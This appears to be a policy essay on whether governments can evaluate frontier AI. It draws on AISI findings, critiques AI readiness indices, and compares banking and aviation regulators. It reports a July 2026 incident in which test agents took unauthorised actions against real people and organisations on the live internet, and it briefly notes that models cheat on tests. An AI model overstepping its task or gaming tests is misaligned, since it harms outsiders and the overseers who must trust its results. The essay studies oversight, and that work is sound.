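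AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, from December 2025, shows what a large team can produce. It names more than 60 contributors and draws on two years of research on more than 30 AI systems. The team used question sets and simulated attacks, had experts try to defeat models' safeguards, and studied how much models help the people who use them. AISI's research on AI persuasion, published in *Science* the same year, had more than 76,000 participants.

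In its 2025 results, which are now dated, AISI reported that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. Success rates in tests of self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Testers also found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they examined.

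By May 2026 the institute estimated that the cyber doubling time was under five months. In December it reported that models could break into a much better defended network than the one they had first compromised in April. If a government had commissioned a single large study from consultants, the findings would have been outdated within half a year.

### The incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, explains that in 10 of 122 runs, agents working on a cyber test had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The institute's investigation found no resulting harm, though in several cases little more than an attentive person had prevented it.

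The testers had given the agents open internet access and disabled the developers' filters to show what a capable attacker could do. In some runs, faulty instructions also led an agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the agents. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models. It had enough technical staff to notice the risk growing as models improved, but admitted that it did not reconsider quickly enough.

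AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had restricted internet access, introduced monitoring during tests, and revised how it designs evaluations and their environments. These changes took about two months, even with several AISI teams working on them and help from the NCSC. A smaller institute might need longer, or decide not to run such tests.

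Restricting internet access also makes elicitation harder. Real attackers can go online, so a model tested without the same tools may appear less capable than it is. Someone has to decide how much risk to accept for a more realistic test, and revisit that decision with each new generation of models.

### How much evaluation work AI agents can do

AI already does some of this work. AISI used frontier models to look for security flaws in its own research platform, and one found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data. The attack combined five steps, and the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project less than £1,000. Agents that can break into the Zero Energy range could presumably check the next range for mistakes before anyone uses it in a test.

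Models can also grade answers. McFadyen and colleagues used a small OpenAI model to grade responses to HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, while ordinary programs checked the code and mathematics. Another AISI tool, optstop, saves computing power by ending an evaluation's runs once the estimates are precise enough. After the July incident, investigators combined automated scanning of the transcripts with manual analysis by experts, because no small team could read everything closely.

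These uses save the most time where the right answer is easy to recognise. For example, an engineer can confirm that a security flaw works once a model has found it. A model's conclusion that another model lacks a dangerous ability is much harder to check, because the evaluation may have failed to bring the ability out. Both models could also have the same weakness, especially if they come from the same developer. Models that cheat on tests may also cut corners when running them, so people need to check a sample of the work by hand.

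Experienced people also have to choose which threats matter, recognise when a test no longer measures what it should, and decide when to stop a test that has become dangerous. Agents seem likely to reduce the need for engineers and graders sooner than the need for experienced evaluators. A new institute could then manage with a smaller staff than AISI's, but would lose more of its ability to test models each time an experienced evaluator left.

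## Readiness indices and what they say about oversight capacity

A readiness index is a composite score that ranks countries on how prepared they are to use or govern AI. Ministers quote these rankings, and a development bank might use one to guess which governments could run evaluations like AISI's. The best-known indices combine dozens of figures on subjects from broadband to AI strategies, but they are a poor guide to this ability because none has a separate score for government staff who can test a frontier model.

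Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) divides most AI indexes into two groups. The first covers a country's preparedness to develop and adopt AI, using figures on research, skills and digital infrastructure, and the second covers governance, ethics and democratic values. An AI testing body fits neither group well, because it needs technical skill but its purpose is governance.

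### How researchers build a composite index

Researchers start by choosing indicators, such as the number of internet users per 100 people or whether the government has an AI strategy. The indicators come in different units, so the researchers convert them to a common scale. The method note for the IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* gives a widely used formula:

(x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min)

Here x is the country's value, and x_min and x_max are the lowest and highest values in the sample. If internet use ranges from 10 to 100 users per 100 people, a country with 82 users scores (82 − 10) / (100 − 10) = 0.8. If the lowest value then rises from 10 to 20, that country's score falls to about 0.78, although its internet use hasn't changed.

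The IMF then averages the indicators within each of four dimensions and gives the four dimensions equal weight, so an indicator counts for more when its dimension has fewer indicators. Each of the ten digital infrastructure indicators is worth 2.5% of the total, while each of the two in regulation and ethics is worth 12.5%. A survey of opinions on whether a country's laws adapt to digital business therefore counts five times as much as the number of fixed telephone lines.

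Finally, the researchers combine the parts into a single score, usually with an arithmetic mean. The invented index below has three equally weighted parts.

| | Strategy | Infrastructure | Evaluation staff | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 60 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Country B | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 | about 49 |

Two countries can both average 50 across an index's three scores even if one of them, country A, has nobody who can test a model. In an arithmetic mean, country A's excellent strategy makes up for its missing staff. A geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, would give country A zero because its staff score is zero.

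The geometric mean also rises more with the first few recruits. If country A hired enough people to score 5 for staff, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 30, while its arithmetic mean would rise only from 50 to 51.7. The larger increase reflects how much a new institute depends on its first experienced evaluators.

A geometric mean would not work well for a broad index, however. In the latest Oxford Insights index, 18 countries score zero for policy capacity. A geometric mean would give all 18 a total of zero, including Bolivia, which scores about 45 for using AI and digital services in its public sector. A simpler remedy is to publish the score for evaluation staff separately and never average it with other scores.

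### What three leading indices measure

In the Government AI Readiness Index 2025, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) rank 195 countries on how far their governments can harness AI to benefit the public. They use 69 indicators of policy, regulation and the economy, grouped into 14 dimensions and six pillars:

- policy capacity, which includes a national vision for AI, resources and international cooperation
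- governance, which covers principles and rules for developing and using AI
- AI infrastructure, meaning computing power, data and the technology that supports them
- public sector adoption
- development and diffusion, which covers the AI industry, research and skills
- resilience, which covers social, economic and environmental challenges as well as risks to safety and security

The weight of each pillar can be inferred from the published scores. The totals of 12 countries, from the United States to Fiji, can be reproduced to within a hundredth of a point using weights of 25% each for infrastructure and for development and diffusion, 15% each for governance and public sector adoption, and 10% each for policy capacity and resilience. Work like AISI's fits best under resilience, where it would be one of several subjects sharing a tenth of the total.

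The IMF's index measures how prepared 174 economies were for AI as of 2023. Its four dimensions are digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The data come from eight institutions, including the World Bank, the International Labour Organization and the World Economic Forum. Few of the indicators concern AI itself. The index includes postal reliability, the average tariff and the share of graduates with science degrees because the IMF is trying to measure how easily an economy could absorb AI.

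The IMF's AI Preparedness Index scores Singapore at 0.80, China at 0.63, India at 0.49, Sri Lanka at 0.43 and Bangladesh at 0.38, according to IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*. It ranks India 72nd, Sri Lanka 92nd and Bangladesh 113th. Oxford Insights ranks India 27th, Sri Lanka 80th and Bangladesh 75th, so Bangladesh is behind Sri Lanka in the IMF index but ahead of it in the Oxford Insights one.

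The Global Index on Responsible AI relates more closely to oversight. Its second edition, from July 2026, covers 135 countries and five dimensions: government use of AI, ethics and sustainability, inclusion and diversity, labour and skills, and trust and safety. According to its *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the Global Center on AI Governance, a think tank, hired a local expert in each country to collect evidence on AI policy, civil society and enabling conditions. The evidence dates from November 2023 to September 2025. The average score was roughly 35 out of 100, with 55 in the Global North and 27 in the Global South.

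The table compares eight developing countries in the two newer indices. All scores are out of 100.

| Country | Oxford rank | Oxford policy capacity | Oxford resilience | Responsible AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 22 | 88.0 | 67.9 | 63.3 |
| Chile | 50 | 92.5 | 56.5 | 61.9 |
| Egypt | 52 | 100.0 | 61.1 | 41.3 |
| Kenya | 68 | 69.0 | 70.7 | 39.5 |
| Nigeria | 70 | 80.5 | 42.7 | 45.9 |
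| Ghana | 78 | 53.5 | 41.8 | 38.4 |
| Benin | 90 | 61.0 | 34.9 | 37.0 |
| Kyrgyzstan | 119 | 16.0 | 34.8 | 51.6 |

Kyrgyzstan has by far the lowest Oxford rank of the eight countries but the third-highest responsible AI score, which puts it second in Asia, ahead of South Korea and Singapore. Its formal rights protections may well be stronger than theirs, but few people would expect it to be better at testing a frontier model.

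UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology diagnoses countries one at a time rather than ranking them. Its questionnaire covers law, society, education, the economy and infrastructure, and much of it calls for written answers. For example, it includes questions about which ministries are responsible for AI governance and who makes up their teams. An honest answer could show that a ministry has two AI specialists, which a composite score would hide. But written answers are hard to compare. Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, describes this as a trade-off, since an assessment that captures more local detail is harder to keep consistent across countries.

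### Documents and working capacity

Oxford Insights gives four countries full marks for policy capacity: Australia, Egypt, Serbia and the UK. The UK, which has AISI, ties with Egypt and Serbia on this pillar, so the scores can't be used to tell how much the three differ in testing ability. Switzerland scores only 39 for policy capacity, despite its leading AI research. It ranks 26th overall, one place above India, which scores 96 for policy capacity but much less than Switzerland for governance. Like A and B in the invented example, the two countries have very different strengths but almost the same total.

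Kenya's resilience score is also puzzling, because it ranks 18th in the world, above those of Canada, the Netherlands and Israel. Kenya is the only country in sub-Saharan Africa that belongs to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its membership may have raised its score. Membership can give officials useful contacts, but a country can join before it has anyone who can run an evaluation.

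Other indicators do measure existing capacity, but mostly for work other than overseeing frontier AI. They count science graduates who may never have worked with a frontier model and supercomputers that may be used for weather forecasting. The IMF's regulation dimension relies entirely on perceptions, so it reflects what people think of a government more than what its inspectors can do.

The Global Index on Responsible AI comes closest to separating promises from practice. Its researchers looked for evidence that governments had implemented their AI frameworks, such as budgets, oversight bodies or monitoring systems. They found it in 55% of cases worldwide and 45% in the Global South. In Africa, the figure was about 66% for frameworks on labour and skills but only 20% for those on ethics and sustainability. Governments there seem to find it easier to start a training programme than to supervise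 AI. But an official budget for either would count as evidence of implementation, and a budget doesn't show whether the officials involved are competent.

Having an AI strategy also distinguishes a country less than it used to, because more countries now have one. The first edition of the index found national strategies in 39% of countries (Global Center on AI Governance, 2024), and the second found a national AI policy or equivalent in 54%. The two editions did not cover exactly the same countries, but Stanford HAI also found that strategies were spreading fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years earlier.

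Levy Yeyati compared seven indices and found an average correlation of 0.33, where 1 would mean that scores rise and fall together perfectly. The Oxford and IMF indices were an exception at 0.93, although the comparison used an Oxford edition from before the new method. Both probably reflect how rich, connected and well administered a country is, so their close agreement doesn't show that they measure oversight capacity. Income and whether a country is in Latin America or the Caribbean together explained 39% of the variation in Oxford scores and 43% in the IMF's.

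A country's rank also depends on who compiles the index. A Chinese research centre ranked China second in the world for AI governance, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). The Global Center on AI Governance, in results published the same month, ranked China fifth in Asia.

### How missing data change a ranking

According to UCLA's *Data Critique*, Oxford Insights replaced missing figures in the 2024 edition of its index with the average for countries in the same region and income group, and dropped countries with less than half the data. This is reasonable for indicators such as mobile subscriptions, where neighbours tend to be similar, but it would be misleading for evaluation staff. A country that had published nothing would score higher because another country in its group had a strong institute.

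The IMF withholds a dimension's score, and the country's total, only when it has less than a quarter of that dimension's variables, so a country with 30% of them would still receive both. When it introduced this rule in December 2024, it removed the totals of nine economies, including Taiwan and Uzbekistan. A month earlier, Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan ranks lowest in Central Asia in Global AI Readiness Index* (2024) had reported Uzbekistan's rank as joint 123rd. The missing variables were in innovation and economic integration, which has six indicators, so the IMF had probably based that dimension, a quarter of Uzbekistan's total, on a single indicator.

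The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, bases *Adopting and governing AI in government* on a survey of governments. The report has no scores for Germany or the United States because neither took part. Omitting the scores is more honest than estimating them, but it means readers cannot use the report to compare the United States, the leading AI power, with other countries.

Countries that publish little in English, or keep their work secret, tend to lose points. *AI Readiness Index 2019* placed China 20th, largely because of missing data. Iida and colleagues ranked China 23rd in 2024 and 8th in 2025, and still think 8th is too low because outsiders can see little of what the government does. Secrecy would be an even bigger problem for an index of evaluation capacity, because much of the work on weapons and cyberattacks happens inside security services.

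Scoring errors can matter as much as missing data. Oxford Insights published its 2025 index in December and replaced it in January to correct some of the scores. BusinessWorld's *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (2025) reported the country's original governance score as 70.84. The corrected score is 83.34. With the weights above, the corrections add almost three points to the Philippines' total. Only about 1.7 points separate Serbia in 40th place from Chile in 50th, so an error of almost three points can move a country past a dozen others.

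### Do governments write strategies to gain rank?

Some governments treat a higher rank as a goal in itself. The President of Uzbekistan's *On the approval of the Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024) set an official target of reaching the top 50 of the Oxford index by 2030. It also made the minister for digital technologies personally accountable for carrying out the resolution. By August 2026 Uzbekistan had risen 25 places to 62nd, according to the President's *Priority tasks defined for the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2026). Saudi Arabia's 2024 strategy aims for a place among the top 15 countries in AI.

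Part of Uzbekistan's rise may come from the new method. Oxford Insights went from 40 indicators in three equally weighted pillars to 69 in six. Other countries also moved a long way between the two editions. Spain, for example, rose from 31st to 13th.

Uzbekistan's scores are highest on the pillars where new policies help most. It has 80.5 for policy capacity and 79.1 for governance, slightly above Singapore's governance score, but only 38.0 for resilience. It trails Chile, in 50th place, by about 3.2 points. If other countries' scores didn't change, Uzbekistan could close that gap by raising policy capacity to 100 and governance to about 87, without hiring anyone who can evaluate a model. It could instead raise its infrastructure score by 13 points. That would cost more, but the government has already put $24 million of computing infrastructure into operation, and officials have proposed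 spending another $70 million.

A government that sets a target for its rank may still have adopted a particular strategy for other reasons, such as coordinating ministries or attracting investors. Levy Yeyati argues that countries "invest for the index", and mentions Latin American governments that published strategies, often in English, with almost no money to implement them, but calls this evidence anecdotal. A better test would compare what governments spent on AI oversight before and after they adopted a strategy, but none of the three indices reports that spending.

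### Where the indices are useful

Low scores are often more informative than high ones. A government with no AI policy, little computing power and poor internet access is very unlikely to have a team that can evaluate frontier models. Yemen and South Sudan score below 25 on every Oxford pillar, so an assessor can conclude without a visit that neither has a safety institute like Britain's. Researchers can therefore use an index to rule countries out, but they need other evidence to confirm that a high-scoring country has the right staff.

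World Bank researchers identified several countries whose IMF scores are higher than their economic structure would predict. A government that wants to improve its digital services could learn more from one of these countries than from Singapore.

Even a strategy written for show has some use, because journalists and opposition politicians can ask why the government has not carried it out. The Global Index on Responsible AI makes this easier by reporting frameworks and implementation separately. It also shows where specific rules are missing. For example, only 18% of countries require public bodies to disclose the algorithmic systems they use.

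Not all publishers of readiness indices oversell them. The IMF, for example, says that its index measures preparedness to adopt AI and advises against using it to rank countries. Most of the trouble comes from readers who treat a score for one thing, such as preparedness to adopt AI, as evidence of another, such as the capacity to oversee it.

Surveys of officials can help an index reflect everyday practice. Public First questioned 3,335 public sector workers in ten countries about the conditions for using AI. The sample was about 300 people per country, so a country's result near 50% has a margin of error of almost six percentage points. Only 36% of respondents worked for national government, and safety institutes have so few staff that a general survey would probably miss them.

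### Measuring evaluation capacity directly

An assessor could find out whether a government can test frontier models by asking about its testing staff and their work. There is a precedent in aviation, where international auditors examine how well states oversee their airlines. Five measures would cover most of what the assessor needs to know.

| Measure | What to collect | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
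| Technical staff in post | People who have run or analysed an evaluation in the past year | Officials may count policy advisers |
| Vacancies | Open technical posts, how long they have been open, offers refused | A body that never advertises has no vacancies |
| Computing budget | Money and machine time reserved for evaluations | Testers may be unable to book a national supercomputer |
| Evaluations completed | Models tested, how many before release, token limits used | Staff may only rerun public benchmarks |
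| Legal powers used | Formal demands for information or access, and the results | Firms may cooperate without formal demands |

Several of the answers for Britain are already public, including the size of AISI's technical staff and the number of AI systems it has studied. The entry for legal powers used would be zero, because AISI has no legal powers over developers. An assessor should report these figures side by side, because that lack of powers would be hard to see in a single average that included the staff numbers.

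The computing measure needs particular care because a highly ranked machine may have little time free for testing. Uzbekistan's new supercomputer was 90% busy within a month of its launch, so a testing team there could find it hard to get time on it. If a country relies on a shared institute, the assessor would need to count only the staff and testing time available to that country.

Governments could manipulate these figures too, for example by giving ordinary software engineers the title of evaluator. An assessor could guard against this by sending every institute the same open-weight model and private tasks, then comparing the results with those of an experienced team. An institute that was poor at elicitation would report much lower scores. AISI's free Inspect software could run the tasks. At the computing prices described earlier, each country's test would probably cost tens of thousands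 of dollars or less.

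## What banking and aviation regulators show about expertise gaps

Financial and aviation regulators show what can happen to public bodies that spend decades overseeing richer firms. AI safety institutes are too new to provide this evidence. The regulators have struggled to hire and keep specialists, and they have let firms' own models or employees do part of the checking.

### Paying financial regulators more than other civil servants

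In 1988 the top civil-service salary in the United States was $75,500. The board that regulated the country's 3,000 savings associations had set up three subsidiaries, two of them specifically to get around that limit, and their top executives earned six-figure salaries. The Los Angeles Times' *Exemptions to Federal Pay Limit Called Illegal* reports that congressional auditors found the exemption of more than 500 regulators from the limit illegal.

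Savings associations were failing in large numbers in 1988. As part of its response, Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act (FIRREA) in 1989, which let bank regulators pay above the civil-service ceilings. The regulators had to tell each other what they paid and try to keep it comparable. According to *Financial Regulators* (2007), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, lawmakers wanted to help the agencies recruit without having them compete for the same people.

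Federal financial regulators mostly stopped losing staff to each other. Of the 15,627 employees who moved or resigned between 1990 and 2006, 86% left the federal government. In 1997, when private employers were hiring heavily, such departures came to about 9% of the workforce, and only 16 people went to another financial regulator.

Congress had left out the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets. Bank regulators earned up to 40% more than SEC staff, according to the SEC's *Pay Parity Implementation*, a 2002 report to Congress. The table compares the share of SEC attorneys who left each year with the share for attorneys across the federal government.

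| Fiscal year | SEC attorneys | All federal attorneys |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 13.9% | 6.5% |
| 1997 | 16.0% | 7.4% |
| 2000 | 17.5% | 8.2% |
| 2001 | 9.9% | 6.6% |

Examiners who left the SEC in 1999 had stayed an average of 1.9 years. The agency tried to examine each investment firm once every five years, so a typical departing examiner would never have examined the same firm twice. GAO's *SEC Operations* (2002) found that staff shortages had delayed important work and left the SEC mostly reacting to events.

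A law passed in January 2002 gave the SEC the same freedom over pay as the bank regulators. Its effect is hard to isolate because turnover had already fallen sharply in 2001. The SEC partly credited special pay rates that began that March, but the technology boom had also ended, leaving fewer private jobs. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2001) found that pay was the main reason people left, but that other issues were also important. In a later GAO survey, staff were more satisfied with their pay.

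The SEC argued that people accept some sacrifice for public service, but not a salary well below that of another regulator doing nearly identical work. It did not try to match the $185,000 to $250,000 that law firms were offering its departing senior attorneys. AISI's allowance for technical staff takes a similar approach.

Higher pay cannot stop a government from shrinking an agency. The SEC lost 871 people, about 18% of its workforce, in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, and most of them took an incentive to leave. Poaching by a bank or an AI laboratory could hardly have done more damage in a year. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) reports that 33 of 61 employees it interviewed said the leavers had unique knowledge or specific expertise, though the interviews were not a representative sample.

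### How large the pay gap became

*Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (Philippon and Reshef, 2012) traces pay in finance from 1909 to 2006. Until 1990, finance workers earned about as much as similarly educated people elsewhere. By 2006 they earned 50% more on average, and finance executives earned 250% more than other executives. The paper links the rise to deregulation, which made financial jobs more complex and increased demand for skilled people.

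Philippon and Reshef also compared finance executives with the highest-paid regulators who were not political appointees. The executives earned 10 times as much as the regulators in 1980 and more than 60 times as much in 2005, or 40 times without bonuses. They conclude that regulators could not attract and retain highly skilled financial workers.

That conclusion is too strong for most jobs. Regulators do not need to hire chief executives to examine loans, and the regulators' salaries in the comparison come from the general scale for senior civil servants, when several bank regulators could pay more than that scale allows. The average premium of 50% is a better guide for an ordinary examiner. Philippon and Reshef estimate that up to half of it compensates for riskier careers, and government jobs usually carry less of that risk. The pay gap is therefore a serious obstacle for most specialist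 posts, but probably insurmountable for only a few.

### Checking a bank's own risk model

The skills gap mattered more once regulators began to rely on banks' own calculations. A bank has to fund part of its lending with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, so that it can absorb losses. The first international Basel rules, from 1988, set the required amount by broad type of loan. Basel II, which the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision published in 2004, let large banks use their own estimates of risk if their national supervisor approved the models behind them.

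For home loans, the capital required for each dollar lent was:

K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √0.15 × G(0.999)) / √0.85) − PD]

PD is the probability that a borrower defaults within a year, and LGD is the share of the loan the bank loses after a default. N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. The 0.15 reflects how much borrowers tend to default together, and the 0.999 means that capital should cover losses in all but the worst year in a thousand. Regulators set the formula, but the bank supplied PD and LGD.

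Suppose a bank has $10 billion in home loans and loses 20% of each loan that defaults. With a default probability of 1%, it needs about $200 million of capital. If its model puts the probability at 0.5%, it needs only $125 million. A bank could easily arrive at the lower estimate honestly if its data came only from a housing boom.

A supervisor who checks only that the paperwork is complete would approve either estimate. To challenge the lower one, a supervisor has to check whether the data include a recession, compare past predictions with actual defaults, and perhaps build a rival model. This work requires statisticians who understand lending, and banks hire from the same group to build their models.

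Regulators can also make the mistake themselves. At an event summarised by the Hoover Institution, the economist Amit Seru described models that US regulators used to predict mortgage defaults before the 2008 financial crisis. The models dated from a time when lenders kept the mortgages they issued. As more lenders sold their mortgages on, they had less reason to screen borrowers carefully, and the models underestimated the risk.

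In 2004 the SEC allowed the largest American investment banks to calculate capital with their own models if they accepted its supervision. It closed the programme in September 2008, after Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed. The SEC's chairman blamed a basic flaw in the programme's design that let banks withdraw whenever they liked. Most American commercial banks had not yet moved to the Basel II capital rules, so the crisis was not a clean test of them.

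The Basel Committee later reduced its dependence on banks' own models. Risk-weighted assets determine how much capital a bank must hold, and under rules the committee agreed in 2017, a bank using its own models can't count total risk-weighted assets as less than 72.5% of what a standard method gives. A floor like this is cruder than a good model, but a supervisor needs far less expertise to enforce it.

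### Do regulators go easy on future employers?

Many of the people who can challenge a bank's model will eventually work for a bank. The revolving door is the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it oversees. Critics worry that it leads to regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve those firms' interests. An official who hopes for a job at a bank might overlook the bank's faults. But the official might instead be strict, to show potential employers a good understanding of the rules.

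Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of 34,064 people who had worked for American bank regulators. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Better-educated staff left sooner, and more people left during economic booms. The fall in retention may be smaller than it looks, because CVs often omit short jobs from decades earlier.

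Lucca and colleagues found that more officials left for the private sector when regulators took more severe action against banks, such as cease-and-desist orders, and that hiring rose even more. If officials earned private jobs by being lenient, fewer should leave when enforcement is strict. The researchers' preferred explanation is that working with complex rules makes staff more valuable to banks. This would give officials a reason to favour complicated rules, which is a different problem from leniency.

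The result does not rule out favours by individual regulators. Strict enforcement gives banks more reason to hire former regulators, including lenient ones. Lucca and colleagues accept that their test is crude and cannot detect smaller-scale distortions.

*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) comes closer to measuring individual behaviour. It followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% later left for private law firms. The study measured how tough each lawyer had been by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the SEC charged the chief executive.

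SEC lawyers who later joined firms specialising in SEC cases had been tougher than the others. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile of specialisation was associated with 28% higher damages and a greater likelihood of criminal proceedings and of charges against the chief executive. This may be because able lawyers win bigger cases and get better offers, but the pattern remained when deHaan and colleagues controlled for education, experience and the likelihood of leaving. Lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were no more lenient or strict than their colleagues.

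The study also found some signs of favours, as enforcement was weaker on some measures when lawyers bound for specialist firms worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or joined firms with many former SEC staff. The study does not cover cases that the SEC never brought. An investigator at the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told The New York Times that POGO had found contacts between current and former staff long before cases reached court. POGO's *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013) describes former SEC employees helping companies to influence rules, resist investigations and win exemptions from the law.

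Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judge the research on SEC staff inconclusive. That seems fair on whether the revolving door weakens the agency as a whole, but the better data count against the simple capture hypothesis that officials who expect private jobs are generally lenient toward the industry.

Sheila Bair, who led the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation during the financial crisis, wants a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they have regulated, PBS reports. Such a ban would probably deter good applicants. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* cites a warning from Lucca and colleagues that limits on movement could make hiring and retention harder.

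The SEC result may not carry over to frontier AI. A law firm that defends clients against the SEC gets more business when the SEC is tough, so it has no reason to hold a lawyer's tough enforcement record against them. An AI developer that hires a government evaluator is usually the one whose models the evaluator tested. It may value someone who found serious flaws in its models, but it is also harmed if those findings delay a release.

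### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have gone further than bank supervisors in using the industry's own experts. For decades, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let manufacturers' employees carry out official checks, a practice called delegation, because manufacturers employ far more engineers than it does and know their designs better. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees could check designs against FAA rules on the agency's behalf. An FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw them.

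The system had a good record. In the five years before the review of the 737 MAX, the world averaged one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Two 737 MAX aircraft then crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

The FAA had approved the MAX in March 2017 as a new version of an aircraft it first certified in 1967. Larger engines had changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing first designed it for certain high-speed turns, but the final version also worked at low speeds, was more aggressive, and could be set off by one faulty sensor.

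The FAA asked a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA had followed its process for modified aircraft, but that this process did not deal properly with the combined effects of many changes, and that some of the agency's rules and guidance were out of date. The panel also warned that an aircraft can comply with every regulation and still be unsafe, especially when complex systems interact in ways regulators did not foresee.

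Delegation made it harder for the FAA to understand MCAS, the 737 MAX's anti-stall software. The FAA knew too little about the software to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The review panel also found undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work. Shepardson and Freed (2019), in *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*, report that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete system in the documents it submitted. The panel suggested that bureaucracy in the delegation programme may have hindered necessary conversations, but it took no position on whether the FAA should delegate.

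Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee were harsher after an 18-month investigation. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and attributed the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight" to regulatory capture. Some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass on important safety information. In 2016, for example, one representative raised concerns inside Boeing but did not relay them to the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler.

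More engineers at the FAA might have spotted the danger in the 737 MAX, but they would also have needed their managers' support. In some cases the FAA had the expertise but did not use it. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reports that the House committee found FAA management had overruled its own technical experts at Boeing's behest.

### What changed after the crashes

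In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individual company employees who act for the agency, and assign its own staff to advise them. The act bars companies from interfering with these employees' work and requires manufacturers to disclose information about critical systems. It also stops the FAA from delegating approval of certain critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots would react.

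In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the act reported that Boeing had reorganised its delegation unit in a way that made retaliation less likely but still possible. The panel also found a gap between what senior managers said about safety and what other employees experienced.

A month earlier, a panel had blown out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because four bolts were missing. This was a production fault, so it does not test the reforms to design approval. But American accident investigators concluded in 2025 that weak FAA oversight of Boeing's factories had contributed. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing, alleging among other things that an employee had pressed a colleague with delegated authority to sign off an aircraft the colleague had judged non-compliant. The proposal came nearly five years after the 2020 act banned this kind of pressure.

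That same month, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Even after two crashes and a new law, the agency chose to supervise delegated work more closely instead of taking it over. Hiring enough engineers to do all the work itself would have been very expensive.

### How countries without aircraft makers manage

Most countries import all their airliners and have few people who could certify one. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, the country where an aircraft is registered is still responsible for its airworthiness. Governments can meet this duty with limited staff in several ways.

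| Approach | Staff needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a foreign design certificate | Inspectors for local airlines | The importer inherits the certifier's mistakes |
| Check selected features of the design | A small team of design specialists | The team may never hear about a dangerous feature |
| Pool staff in a regional body | Shared inspectors and a national contact | Members still need their own laws and enforcement |

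The European Union and Canada both checked the 737 MAX themselves before the crashes. Both have large aircraft makers and experienced design staff, but they approved the plane without recognising the danger of MCAS. Their checks added little protection because they relied on much of the same information from Boeing and the FAA.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well countries oversee aviation. Its auditors ask many questions about eight elements of oversight, including laws, surveillance, and qualified technical staff, and ICAO publishes the share of satisfactory answers. Staffing has typically been among the weakest elements. ICAO reports it separately, so a country with excellent laws can't hide a lack of inspectors as it could in a readiness index. But the audits cover a state's oversight system, so a good score does not show that its engineers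 could find a fault in a new aircraft.

ICAO can't ground a country's airlines, but other governments can act on its findings. In 2015 it publicly flagged a serious safety concern in Thailand, which had certified airlines without adequate checks. Japan and South Korea blocked new Thai services, and the FAA downgraded Thailand's rating. Thailand created a new regulator and rechecked its airlines, and ICAO removed the warning in 2017. Although Thailand had a strong commercial reason to hire inspectors, the FAA did not restore its rating until April 2025, nearly ten years after the downgrade.

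Regional bodies let countries share specialists. The Pacific Aviation Safety Office provides inspectors to small island states, and the East African Community has its own safety agency. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) goes further and certifies aircraft designs for all its members. Pooling can weaken a member's own capacity. When Britain left EASA at the end of 2020, its national regulator had to rebuild a design-certification team for work that EASA had done since 2003.

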